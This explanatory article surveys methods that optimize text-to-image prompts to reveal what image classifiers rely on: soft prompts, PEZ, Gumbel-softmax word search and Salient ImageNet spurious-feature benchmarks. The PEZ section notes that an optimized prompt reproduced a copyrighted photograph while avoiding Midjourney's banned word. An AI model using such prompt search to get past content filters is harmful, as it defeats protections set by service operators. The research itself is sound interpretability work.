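# Optimizing text prompts of text-to-image models to explain image classifiers

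## How a text-to-image generator can probe an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list. Most of the classifiers discussed here learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Training only rewards correct labels, so a classifier can become accurate by relying on whatever tends to surround an object in the photographs. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of a network that associated cows with green pasture and then failed on cows standing on a sandy beach. Test accuracy does not reveal this problem, because most of the cows in the test photographs also stand on grass.

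One way to study what an image classifier responds to is to search for pictures that raise a label's score as far as possible, then look at them. Several recent methods do this with a text-to-image generator, a model that produces pictures from a written description (the prompt). They leave both networks unchanged and search for a prompt whose pictures score highly. The prompt and its pictures then serve as hypotheses about what drives the score. Words make these hypotheses easy to state and check, but they may also limit what the search can find, because a prompt can lead only to things that language and the generator's captioned training pictures cover. The main question is how much this limits the search, since other methods steer the picture directly and don't need words.

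### Activation maximization

A classifier processes a picture through layers of units, or neurons, each of which outputs a single number called its activation. The output layer has one unit per class. Its raw outputs are called logits, and a final normalization converts them into probabilities that add up to one. "Class score" can mean either a logit or a probability. The units before the output layer are called hidden units, and nobody assigns them a meaning in training. In the common ResNet-50 architecture, the last hidden layer (the penultimate layer) has 2,048 units, and each class's logit is a weighted sum of their activations. A penultimate unit with a large weight for a cow class is therefore an obvious place to look for a response to pasture.

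Activation maximization searches for an input that makes the activation of a chosen unit, or the score of a chosen class, as high as possible. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic form of this search, which starts from a random image, uses backpropagation to compute how each pixel's colour should change to raise the activation, changes the pixels a little and repeats. The network's weights, which backpropagation adjusted during training, stay fixed.

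Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons to generate images rather than search a large photograph collection for the pictures that activate the classifier most. The training photographs may be unknown, even a large collection lacks many informative images, and it is unclear which contents of a real photograph caused the activation. For example, if a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates the lawn-mower unit, the grass may or may not matter. The grass is more likely to matter if it appears in an image built from scratch to activate that unit.

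Pixels give the search too much freedom. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 adjustable numbers, and hardly any of the possible settings look like a photograph. Training shaped the classifier's behaviour only on photographs, so other images can produce very high activation for no reason a person could recognize. A search that only maximizes activation tends to produce these "fooling" images, which excite the unit but don't resemble anything.

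Researchers first responded with hand-made restrictions, such as blurring the image during the search or penalizing abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Nguyen and colleagues replaced these with a learned one. They took an image generator, a network that rebuilds ImageNet pictures from a compressed code, and searched over codes instead of pixels:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\right]$$

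Here $y$ is the code, $G(y)$ is the picture, and $\Phi_h$ is the activation of unit $h$. The last term, weighted by $\lambda = 0.005$, discourages extreme codes. The search is now limited to pictures that the generator can produce, and it found recognizable lipsticks and table lamps.

The recognizable part may therefore come from the generator and be little evidence about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three more classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the first, they cut the altered pictures into quarters and shuffled them at random; for the second, they swapped the colour channels; and for the third, they blurred the pictures. With the same generator as before, the units for altered classes yielded cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail, so the generator does not simply overwrite what a unit has learned.

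However, the test covers layout, colour and sharpness. It doesn't address the worry raised by the lawn mower, that a generator trained on pictures of mowers mostly standing on lawns might add the grass by itself. The pictures also look good partly because the team chose its search settings by how good the images looked. The team found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was.

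### A text-to-image model as a function

Text-to-image models can generate a much broader range of images, and users can steer them with words. The usual choice is Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model trained on a large set of captioned images. For probing a classifier, the model is a function $x = G(t, z)$, where $t$ is the prompt, $z$ is random noise and $x$ is the generated image.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) describes how a text-to-image generator works. A text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, turns the prompt into a list of vectors called a text embedding. The noise latent $z$ is an array of random numbers in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrink pictures and expand them again. A denoising network estimates the noise in the latent, removes part of it, and repeats this until the latent is clean.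 The decoder half of the autoencoder then expands the clean latent into pixels. The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers in the denoising network. At each location in the latent, these layers weight the prompt's vectors and mix them in, so the word "flower" can affect one region of the picture more than another.

With a widely used sampling rule, DDIM, one denoising step from noise level $s$ to $s-1$ is

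$$z_{s-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{s-1}}\,\frac{z_s - \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_s}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{s-1}}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the network's noise estimate, given the current latent, the step and the text embedding, and $\alpha_s$ is a fixed schedule that rises towards 1 as the latent gets cleaner. The fraction is the current guess at the clean latent. The last term puts back a smaller dose of the estimated noise. No fresh randomness comes in along the way, so the same $t$ and $z$ always give the same picture. Every operation is also differentiable, which means that backpropagation can in principle carry a gradient from the classifier's score all the way back to the prompt.

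Backpropagation through the generator requires the intermediate results of every denoising step, and Augustin and colleagues note that storing them all exceeds the memory of a graphics card. They use gradient checkpointing, which discards most of these results and recomputes them when needed. This saves memory but takes more time. *DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) instead reduces the number of denoising steps. It uses latent consistency models, which treat the denoising path as the solution of a differential equation and produce a usable picture in fewer than ten steps, whereas ordinary diffusion may take hundreds.

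*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses only four steps, with an add-on for Stable Diffusion. It reports about ten minutes of prompt optimization per class, in experiments run on three H100 processors. At that rate, processing all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take about a week, which is slow for a visualization tool but acceptable for a one-time audit.

### The common objective

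With the generator in place, the search problem is short to write down:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\phi_j(G(t, z))\right]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the response of unit $j$ in the classifier, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random noise latents. For a class, Pennisi and colleagues instead minimize the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. This penalizes a prompt heavily if $p$ is near zero for some of its pictures. The objective has no separate term for realism because the generator already produces realistic pictures.

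The average over $z$ is important. When Pennisi and colleagues optimized against a single fixed noise latent, the prompt overfitted to it and could no longer produce varied pictures, so they draw a new $z$ at every step. Features that recur across many random starts then probably come from the prompt, though they may also come from tendencies of the generator, which the average does not remove. A good $t^*$ describes a whole family of pictures, whereas a search over codes like that of Nguyen and colleagues yields one picture at a time.

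For ImageNet's "bee" class, the prompt that Pennisi and colleagues optimized for CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, produced pictures of flowers with no bee in them, whereas the 2016 method kept producing bees. For the same class on a ResNet-50, a variant of their search that allows only real words returned "a picture of flower cluster". An observer still has to work out what the pictures have in common, but the phrase is already a hypothesis: flowers alone may be enough for the ResNet-50 to answer "bee". Anyone with photographs of flowers and no insects can test it. A high "bee" score on those photographs would show that the classifier does not need the bee, but not how much a visible bee would add to the score.

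### Where the search takes place

The prompt-based methods share this objective but differ in what they allow $t$ to be. That choice also determines how much access to the classifier they need.

DiffExplainer searches for a soft prompt, a set of continuous vectors that replace the word vectors in the prompt. These vectors can lie between those of real words or far from all of them, so people generally can't read them and have to look at the generated images instead. The search uses gradients, so it requires the classifier's weights.

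DEXTER searches over vocabulary tokens (words and pieces of words), so the result is a hard prompt that a person can read. Like DiffExplainer, it needs gradients, but it also needs a way to make the choice of a word differentiable, because a word can't change gradually from "flower" to "bee".

When the prompt is free text, the search can work without gradients. In *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrite an ordinary prompt in response to a verbal summary of how the class score is changing. This requires only the classifier's output probabilities, so it would work on a commercial system that users can query but not inspect. However, probabilities provide less information than gradients. A gradient indicates how to change each pixel to improve the score, while a probability is one number per image, so the language models have to supply the ideas about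 what to try next. An interface that returns only class probabilities also gives no access to hidden units.

DiffExplainer, DEXTER and UNBOX share three authors (Matteo Pennisi, Simone Palazzo and Concetto Spampinato), so when one system serves as the baseline for the next, the comparison is not independent.

DiG-IN, which comes from a different group, optimizes the image generation directly instead of searching for a prompt. Augustin and colleagues adjust the noise latent, and a separate set of conditioning vectors for each denoising step, until the picture has the desired effect on the classifier. This also requires gradients. The optimization starts from a prompt, but the result need not match any words. They argue that finding a prompt for whatever excites a unit is as hard as the original problem, since nobody has a description of it beforehand. That seems right for prompts written by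 hand. It is less clearly right for prompts found by a search, and the methods above in effect rely on it being wrong in that case.

### Salient ImageNet

Judging these methods requires an independent record of what a classifier relies on. Much of this work uses Salient ImageNet, in which Singla and Feizi define core features as visual features that are always part of the object, and spurious features as ones that tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. The labels are based on an adversarially robust ResNet-50, a network trained to withstand small pixel changes computed to mislead it. Its penultimate units correspond to things a person can recognize more often than those of a standard network.

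For each class, Singla and Feizi took the training images that the network assigns to that class, computed the mean activation of every penultimate unit, and multiplied each mean by the unit's weight in the class logit. They kept the five units with the largest products. Five crowd workers then judged each pair of class and unit. They saw a description of the class, the five photographs that most activated the unit, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and "feature attacks", which are photographs altered to raise the unit's activation further. A feature attack is activation maximization on pixels, and it produces visible changes because the network is robust. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the attack showed that the unit responded to the wires. If most workers placed the feature in the background or in a separate object, the pair counted as spurious.

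The original study covered 232 classes and found that 160 of 1,160 class-unit pairs were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes, with 630 spurious pairs among 5,000. In 15 classes, including "seat belt", all five units were spurious, and these classes have become standard test cases. Each label applies to a pair, so the same unit can be spurious for one class and core for another. For example, one unit that seems to detect mountains is spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano".

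The workers judged where a feature lies but did not measure its effect on the prediction. Singla and Feizi measured some effects by adding noise to the marked regions and testing a standard ResNet-50. That network was 95.4% accurate on the class "drake". Noise over any of the spurious features, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over core features, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6. For some classes, then, the labeled features affect predictions even in a network other than the one they came from.

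The results are less reliable for spurious features. When Singla and colleagues had workers check whether a unit's heatmaps showed the same visual attribute across a larger set of photographs, 96.48% of the core pairs passed, compared with 86.83% of the spurious pairs. The procedure may also miss signals that have no specific location in the image. Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples.

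## Optimizing continuous text embeddings by gradient descent

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, looks up a vector for each token in a table, and passes these vectors through a neural network, which outputs the text embedding. The network accepts any vectors of the right length, including ones not in the table, so a search can adjust the vectors directly instead of choosing among words.

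For image generators, this idea comes from textual inversion, which *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf et al., 2022) introduced to make a generator draw one particular object, such as a user's own teapot. The method uses three to five photographs of the object and adds a made-up word to the vocabulary. It keeps the generator frozen and adjusts only the new word's vector, until the generator reproduces the photographs from prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the made-up word.

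The learned vector captured details that captions missed. Gal and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe each object well enough for an artist to recreate it, in at most 12 or at most 30 words. Images generated from these captions reproduced the most prominent features but lost finer ones, such as the colour pattern on the teapot. One vector can therefore hold visual information that is hard to put into words. This is useful if a classifier relies on a feature that has no name, but nobody can identify the feature by reading the vector.

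### The search procedure

DiffExplainer, which Pennisi and colleagues published in *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in 2025 after a preprint in 2024, keeps the learned vectors and replaces the photographs with a classifier. The prompt is a sequence of token vectors, of which some are fixed and at least one is free. The smallest version has a marker for the start of the text, one free vector and a marker for the end. The search then runs as follows:

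1. Give the free vectors starting values and draw a random noise latent.
2. Run the prompt through the text encoder, and generate an image in fewer than ten denoising steps.
3. Give the image to the classifier and compute $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target class.
4. Backpropagate through the classifier, the decoder, the denoising steps and the text encoder to the free vectors.
5. Change the free vectors slightly to lower the loss, draw a new noise latent, and repeat from step 2.

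In symbols, Pennisi and colleagues look for

$$t^* = \arg\min_t\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\left[\mathrm{CE}\big(\phi(D(\epsilon(z, \tau(t)))),\, c\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the text encoder, $\epsilon$ is the whole denoising process, $D$ is the decoder, $\phi$ is the classifier and $c$ is the target class. CE is cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p$ for a single target class.

Gradient descent changes only the free vectors. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, each of these vectors has 768 numbers, while a small image has about 150,000 pixel values. The search therefore has much less freedom to construct an image that fools the classifier.

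Because the search maximizes a probability, and the probabilities of all classes add up to one, an image can score higher for "bee" either by adding evidence for a bee or by removing evidence for the other classes. The best image is therefore the one that most clearly separates "bee" from the other classes, which may not be the one with the most evidence for a bee.

### Why the noise changes at every step

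Optimizing a prompt with a fixed noise latent $z$ can overfit its vectors to the layout that this noise produces. With different noise, the same prompt might produce an image with a different layout and a low score.

Drawing a new $z$ at each step makes each gradient a noisy estimate of the gradient of the average objective. Changes that help for most values of $z$ accumulate, while a change that helps only one image tends to be undone a few steps later. Resampling also makes the search less steady, because the objective changes slightly at every step.

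A search can also use several noise latents per step. *Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Schwartz, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2023) learns a vector from a classifier in a very similar way, though mainly to make generated images more accurate. They tried between one and six images per step and chose five. With larger batches, the vector captured more generic features of the class but took somewhat longer to converge.

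Even with averaging over noise, a search can miss features that affect the classifier. For example, a flower and a honeycomb might both raise a classifier's score for "bee", but each search returns one prompt, which may cover only the flower. The obvious way to look for other features is to repeat the search from different starting vectors.

### Fixed wording as a probe

The fixed part of the prompt can contain ordinary words. Pennisi and colleagues put "a texture of" or "a shape of" in front of the free vector and optimize it for the same objective. The generator then tends to produce textures or shapes, which narrows the search to those that the classifier assigns to the class. The older methods that optimize pixels or image codes have no equally simple way to narrow the search.

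However, the objective does not enforce the wording, so the free vector can pull the image away from the words in front of it. The probe works only to the extent that "a texture of" still makes the generator produce textures. The search will also return some texture even for a classifier that barely responds to texture, so interpreting the result requires comparing the textures' class scores with those of images from an unrestricted prompt.

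Fixed words in a prompt can also rule out some findings. Schwartz and colleagues include the class name, as in "a photo of a [learned token] tiger cat", which suits their goal of producing a good picture of a tiger cat. But with the class name in the prompt, the generator will nearly always draw some version of the named object, and the learned token can only modify it. DiffExplainer's smallest prompt leaves the class name out, so it can produce a picture of flowers for "bee".

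### Class results

In the preprint, Pennisi and colleagues compare DiffExplainer with three older activation maximization methods on CaffeNet, including a 2016 method by Nguyen and colleagues. For "ostrich", the 2016 method produces whole ostriches, while DiffExplainer's image emphasizes the legs. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produces dogs, snow and trees but no sled. For "flagpole", it produces the flag of the United States. The results are similar for some classes on the robust ResNet-50. For "padlock", the search returns a pattern of wood with no padlock.

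Pennisi and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2016 method to the generators' training data. The older generator learned from ImageNet, so it can only recombine what ImageNet photographs contain, and for "bee" it keeps producing bees. A text-to-image model learns from a much wider range of images. This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also differ in what they search over and how they restrict the search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. The two results are also compatible, since CaffeNet may give a high "bee" score both to pictures of bees and to pictures of flowers alone.

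These pictures could have other explanations. ImageNet has very few flower classes, so a classifier shown only flowers may choose "bee" because no available label fits better. That would still be a real property of the classifier, but it would be less worrying in an application where flowers had their own label. In the flagpole pictures, the choice of flag could come from the generator. If its captioned training pictures show the American flag more often than others, a prompt that means roughly "flag" will produce American flags regardless of how the classifier scores them. One could check this by counting which flags the generator draws for a plain prompt such as "a flag on a pole" and comparing the classifier's scores for different flags.

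All of these results are qualitative. They are selected pictures for a handful of classes, so we can't tell how often the search leaves out the object or how often an observer draws the right conclusion from the images.

Pennisi and colleagues also tried a case in which they knew the bias, because they had put it there. They trained a ResNet-50 to estimate age from faces in FairFace, a dataset with labels for age, gender and ethnicity. In their modified training set, each age range came with a single ethnicity:

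| Age range | Ethnicity in the training photographs |
|---|---|
| 10–19 | Black |
| 20–29 | East Asian |
| 30–39 | Latino-Hispanic |
| 40–49 | Middle Eastern |
| 50–59 | South East Asian |
| 60–69 | White |

The images that DiffExplainer produced for each age class showed the matching ethnicity, along with details related to age. This is better evidence than the CaffeNet pictures because the correct answer is known. But the test is about as easy as possible, since age and ethnicity coincide perfectly in the training set and ethnicity is a conspicuous attribute that a text-to-image model can draw well. The perfect correlation also means that we can't tell from the images how much the classifier relies on each attribute. A weaker correlation, say 70% instead of 100%, would be closer to the biases that occur in practice. This test is also qualitative.

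The main limitation that Pennisi and colleagues report is unstable convergence. Depending on the random seed, the search sometimes gets stuck in a local optimum and produces unclear images. If one seed gives flowers and another gives something unrecognizable, an auditor might keep the flowers because they make sense, which would favour biases that people already expect. Running several seeds and recording the score each one reaches would reduce this problem. Pennisi and colleagues also warn that the generator may produce sexual or otherwise unsuitable images during a search.

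### What a learned vector can carry

Schwartz and colleagues measure how much the vector of a single learned token can capture from a classifier. Without this token, Stable Diffusion often generates the wrong object for a class name, such as a tiger for "tiger cat". They initialize the token with the vector of an ordinary word ("a" for ImageNet, "bird" for a bird classifier) and train it with the same cross-entropy loss as DiffExplainer. To save memory, they backpropagate through only the last denoising step and treat the latent entering that step as fixed, even though it also depends on the token.

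They then generated 100 images per class, with and without the token, and counted how many the classifier recognized. Adding the token raised the share from 70.5% to 74.5% on ImageNet, and from 39.7% to 57.9% on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species that differ in small details such as throat colour.

The classifier that scored these images had also guided the search, so the token might encode features that only this classifier responds to. Schwartz and colleagues examined this in two experiments. The first used a separate classifier trained on 10,000 species. On the 179 bird species it shares with the CUB classifier, it recognized 32.8% of the images generated with tokens learned from the CUB classifier, and 28.5% without them. This gain is much smaller, though the second classifier also has a much harder task. They also trained new classifiers on generated images alone and tested them on real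 photographs of the CUB species. Accuracy was 48.6% with the learned tokens and 37.1% without. The tokens must contain a good deal of real information about birds, since training on artefacts would not have improved accuracy on photographs.

Learned tokens also changed the object's surroundings. For "American lobster", the images showed a lobster on a plate, and for "horizontal bar" they mostly showed athletes in a gym. Schwartz and colleagues checked 100 ImageNet training photographs of these classes by hand and found that 55% of the lobster photographs showed the animal on a plate as food, and 95% of the horizontal bar photographs included an athlete. In another experiment, they learned a token from a face classifier's "bald" label, and the person in the image turned into an old man, which suggests that age and baldness were correlated in the training photographs.

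The lobster result compares the images with an independent record, a check that the DiffExplainer class pictures lack. It confirms that the association exists in the training data, but it doesn't measure how much the classifier's score depends on the plate. That would require comparing lobsters with and without plates. Schwartz and colleagues also caution that a preference for one kind of image may only reflect a local minimum of their search, the same problem that Pennisi and colleagues report.

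A learned vector can also carry something that people looking at the images would not notice. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, use a similar search to produce natural adversarial examples, which are realistic images that a person labels correctly and a classifier gets wrong. They start from a prompt such as "a high-quality image of a cat" and adjust only the vector for "cat":

$$\min_{\hat{e}}\ L\big(F(G(z, \hat{e})),\, y\big) + \lambda R(\hat{e}, e)$$

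Here $e$ is the original vector for "cat" and $\hat{e}$ is the adjusted one. $F$ is the classifier, $y$ is the label used in the loss, and the loss $L$ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. The term $R$ penalizes distance from the original vector, so that the image still shows a cat. Lin and colleagues often set $\lambda$ to zero in short searches, because the vector can't move far in a few steps.

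The researchers tested this on a ResNet-50 with ten ImageNet classes, including broccoli, gorilla and microphone, and 20 noise latents per class. All 200 starting images were classified correctly. A search counted as successful if, within 20 steps, it produced an image that the classifier got wrong while a human judge (one of the researchers) still saw the original class. Of the searches, 43.5% succeeded, after about ten steps on average. During the searches, 24 of 400 broccoli images no longer looked like normal broccoli, although Stable Diffusion also failed on 8 of 100 before any optimization.

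A mismatch between what a person sees and what the classifier answers is also a problem for DiffExplainer. If a small change to a vector can turn the classifier away from the right class without changing what a person would call the image, a small change might also raise a class score for reasons a person can't see. An observer would then credit the effect to the most obvious object in the images. The danger is probably smaller in DiffExplainer, because a hidden cue would have to work from many different starting points, whereas Lin and colleagues keep $z$ fixed and need only one image to be misclassified. Their success rate doesn't show whether an adjusted vector would keep fooling the classifier under new noise.

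Lin and colleagues also compared optimizing at different points in the model. Adjusting the text embedding (the encoder's output) succeeded in 20% of searches, and adjusting the noise latent in 10%. They suspect that changes to the text embedding spread over positions unrelated to the class, such as the padding after the prompt, and that the latent's gradient weakens as it passes back through the denoising steps. These results support DiffExplainer's choice to adjust vectors before the encoder. They are weak evidence against methods like DiG-IN that optimize the latent, because a search of only 20 steps may favor the method that improves fastest over one that would do better with more steps. DiG-IN also adjusts the conditioning at each denoising step, which this comparison didn't include.

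### Reading a soft prompt

The simplest way to put a soft prompt into words is to find the vocabulary token whose vector is closest to the learned one. Pennisi and colleagues suggest something like this for the "bee" class, where they describe the learned embedding as moving closer to "flower". In that case, the images match the word.

The nearest words can be badly misleading, because a prompt that works well for one task can look like the instructions for another. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed this for language models in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained soft prompts that made GPT-2 perform five text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, while pulling the learned vectors towards an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, which were either instructions for a different task or random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words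 had an overlap of at least 94% with the unrelated text, while accuracy fell by 2% or less relative to an unrestricted soft prompt.

This result only partly carries over to image generators. Khashabi and colleagues forced the vectors to match unrelated text, which shows that such vectors exist but not that an ordinary search usually finds them. They do note that ordinary soft prompts tend to land near irrelevant words. The effect was weaker for short prompts, where four vectors were hardly enough to match the unrelated text and keep the accuracy, and DiffExplainer's smallest prompt has one free vector. Still, there is no good reason to trust the nearest word without looking at the images.

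Although the vectors in a soft prompt need not match words, language still partly constrains them because they have to pass through an encoder trained on captions. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard this route through text as an information bottleneck. DiffExplainer's main search has this constraint, and a person still has to look at the images and put the hypothesis into words. This is easy for "bee", because flowers fill the picture, but harder for "dog sled", because the dogs, the snow and the trees always appear together and the soft prompt doesn't show which of them matters.

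## Optimizing real words by gradient descent

Restricting a search to real words produces a phrase that a person can read and test. But gradient descent can't choose words directly. Picking a token from the text encoder's table amounts to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The search picks the token with the highest score, and a small change in the token scores usually leaves the same token on top. The prompt, the image and the class score then stay the same, so the gradient is zero. When the top token does change, the class score jumps, and the gradient is undefined at that point.

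Longer phrases have too many token combinations to try them all. With six free words and a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, there are around $10^{27}$ combinations. The methods below instead use gradients to update continuous variables, while the prompt itself consists of real tokens.

### Projection to the nearest token

The crudest approach is to optimize a soft prompt and replace each vector with the closest token vector at the end. This usually ruins the prompt. A more careful approach does the replacement after every step:

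$$P_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_E\left[P_i - \eta\,\nabla L(P_i)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the list of prompt vectors, $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathrm{Proj}_E$ moves each vector to its nearest neighbour in the token table $E$. The prompt now always consists of real tokens, but the search can get stuck. Suppose the tokens are points on a line at 0 and 1, and the search starts at 0. If each step moves the prompt by 0.1, the projection returns it to 0 every time, so it never reaches 1.

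Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with an algorithm called PEZ, which keeps an unrounded copy of the prompt:

$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla_{P'} L(P')$$

PEZ computes the gradient at the real tokens $P'$ but applies it to the continuous copy $P$, with step size $\gamma$, so small steps can add up. In the example, $P$ reaches 0.6 after six steps and the prompt switches to the token at 1. The idea comes from training networks with binary weights, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights had already worked better than rounding them after each step.

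Wen and colleagues built PEZ for prompt inversion, finding a prompt that makes a generator reproduce a given picture. Computing the gradient through the generator takes a lot of compute, so they instead use CLIP, whose text encoder $f$ and image encoder $g$ map matching captions and pictures to similar vectors. The loss is $1 - S(f(P), g(x))$, where $P$ is the prompt, $x$ is the target picture and $S$ is cosine similarity. Someone who studies a classifier has no target picture, so they can't use this loss. PEZ's projection rule would still apply, but the gradient would have to pass through the whole generator.

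The resulting prompts are only partly readable, because they mix real words with fragments and sometimes emojis. The real words can be informative. For example, one prompt contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main elements of its target picture. But the images may also contain things that an optimized prompt doesn't name. The image service Midjourney had banned the word "Afghan" because of a copyright problem with a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, and PEZ found a prompt without the word that still reproduced the photograph.

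In Wen and colleagues' experiments with PEZ, restricting prompts to real tokens lowered accuracy on a language task but improved image generation. When they optimized prompts that made the language model GPT-2 Large judge whether film reviews were positive, a soft prompt reached 93.4% accuracy and PEZ about 88%. They also optimized prompts on CLIP and then gave them to Stable Diffusion. On pictures from the LAION dataset, the similarity between target and generated image was 0.697 for PEZ and 0.408 for a soft prompt of the same length, even though both models use the same text encoder. The soft prompt had probably fitted peculiarities of CLIP's matching score that have little effect on the generator. Real tokens seem to reduce this overfitting, which would also be useful when the score comes from a classifier. They don't eliminate it, since longer PEZ prompts kept improving the CLIP loss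 while the generated images were best at about 16 tokens.

### The Gumbel-softmax

Another way to choose tokens is to draw them at random and adjust the probabilities by gradient descent. The search keeps a logit $l_v$ for every token $v$, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. A random draw has no useful derivative by itself. The Gumbel-softmax, which two teams published in 2017, gets around this by moving the randomness into separate noise terms, $g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$, where $u_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Taking the token with the largest $l_v + g_v$ selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. For the gradient, a smooth function then replaces "take the largest":

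$$y_v = \frac{\exp\big((l_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_w \exp\big((l_w + g_w)/\tau\big)}$$

The lower the temperature $\tau$, the closer $y$ comes to a one-hot vector. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three words, "flower", "bee" and "car", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the noise terms are 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, and "bee" is drawn because its total is highest. At $\tau = 1$, the entries of $y$ are about 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04. At $\tau = 0.1$, the entry for "bee" rises to about 0.98.

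A blend of 58% "bee" and 39% "flower" is not a word, so a common version of the method sends the one-hot vector for "bee" to the generator and uses the smooth values only to compute the gradient. The gradient is then an approximation. Each token's score is $E_v \cdot \partial L/\partial e$, where $E_v$ is the token's vector and $e$ is the vector that the encoder received. "Flower" scores well if moving a little from "bee" toward "flower" would lower the loss. But "flower" may be far away, and the loss there may be quite different from what that small step suggests. The random draws partly make up for this, because the search will sometimes try "flower" itself.

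Pennisi and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax in the variant of DiffExplainer that returns real words. They optimize one vector with an entry for each token in the encoder's vocabulary, turn it into an approximately one-hot vector, and multiply it by the token table. The rest of the search stays the same. This variant produced the phrase "a picture of flower cluster" for "bee". They describe the variant as optimizing a single token, although the phrase has two words after "a picture of". The phrase is their only example, so it shows that the search can work but not how often it does.

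The search also looks hard. It has to learn a separate preference for each of the 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary, and each image tests only one of them. Nothing in the set-up favours words that make sense after "a picture of" over word fragments and punctuation.

### How DEXTER chooses words

DEXTER, which Carnemolla and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, gets the logits from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. For a single word, the sentence is "a picture of a …", with a blank at the end. For several words, it has six blanks: "a picture of a … with … and … and … and … and …". One step of the search works as follows:

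1. Put a learned vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence and give both to BERT.
2. For each blank, BERT outputs a logit for every one of its 30,522 tokens.
3. The Gumbel-softmax, with $\tau = 1$, draws one token per blank.
4. A matrix of zeros and ones translates these tokens into CLIP's vocabulary.
5. CLIP's text encoder processes the completed sentence, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates one image in four denoising steps.
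6. The classifier evaluates the image. As in DiffExplainer, the loss is $-\log p$ for a class or minus the activation for a hidden unit.
7. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through all these stages, and gradient descent changes the learned vector.

The search adjusts only the 768 numbers, while BERT, the text encoder, the generator and the classifier stay frozen. Carnemolla and colleagues run between 1,000 and 5,000 steps, depending on the task.

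The translation in step 4 is necessary because BERT and CLIP divide text into different tokens. The matrix has a row for each BERT token and a column for each CLIP token. If a BERT token has a CLIP counterpart, its row contains a single 1, and otherwise the row is all zeros. An unmatched token therefore reaches the text encoder as a vector of zeros, which carries no meaning. The search tends to move away from such tokens, which in effect excludes these words regardless of what the classifier responds to.

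DEXTER's learned vector only changes which words BERT predicts, whereas DiffExplainer's soft prompt is an input to the generator. DEXTER's generator receives the finished sentence and random noise, so the vector can't add visual details that a reader of the sentence would miss. This is probably DEXTER's main advantage over finding the nearest word for a soft prompt, because a person reads the same phrase that produced the images.

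The small number of parameters also ties the six blanks together. They all depend on the same vector, so making "snow" more likely in one blank can also change the word probabilities in the others. BERT fills the blanks in a single pass, so the word drawn for one blank does not affect the words drawn for the rest. BERT's own predictions about which words fit the sentence also affect which words the search tries.

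### The auxiliary loss

In early experiments, the classifier's gradient was too small by the time it reached the learned vector, and the search converged slowly or not at all. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a target much closer to the vector. For each blank, the search remembers the best word so far, called the pseudo-label, and trains the vector to make BERT predict it. The total loss is

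$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} \ell_{\text{act}}(n_k) - \sum_{i} \log s_{i,y_i}$$

where $n_k$ is the response of the $k$-th target unit, $\ell_{\text{act}}$ is the loss from step 6, $y_i$ is the pseudo-label for blank $i$ and $s_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that BERT gives to it. The gradient of the second sum passes only through BERT.

Each pseudo-label has a reference loss, which starts at infinity. DEXTER keeps a list of all the losses that a word has produced in a given blank, and replaces the pseudo-label with that word only if their mean is below the reference loss. It uses the mean because each step generates a single image, so a poor word may get a low loss by chance, depending on the noise latent.

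As an invented example, suppose that the reference loss is 1.2 (a class probability of about 30%) and the search draws "harbour" for the second time. Its first image had a loss of 2.5 (8%) and the new one has a loss of 0.3 (74%). The mean of 1.4 is higher than the reference loss, so the search does not adopt "harbour", although it would have done so based on the new loss alone.

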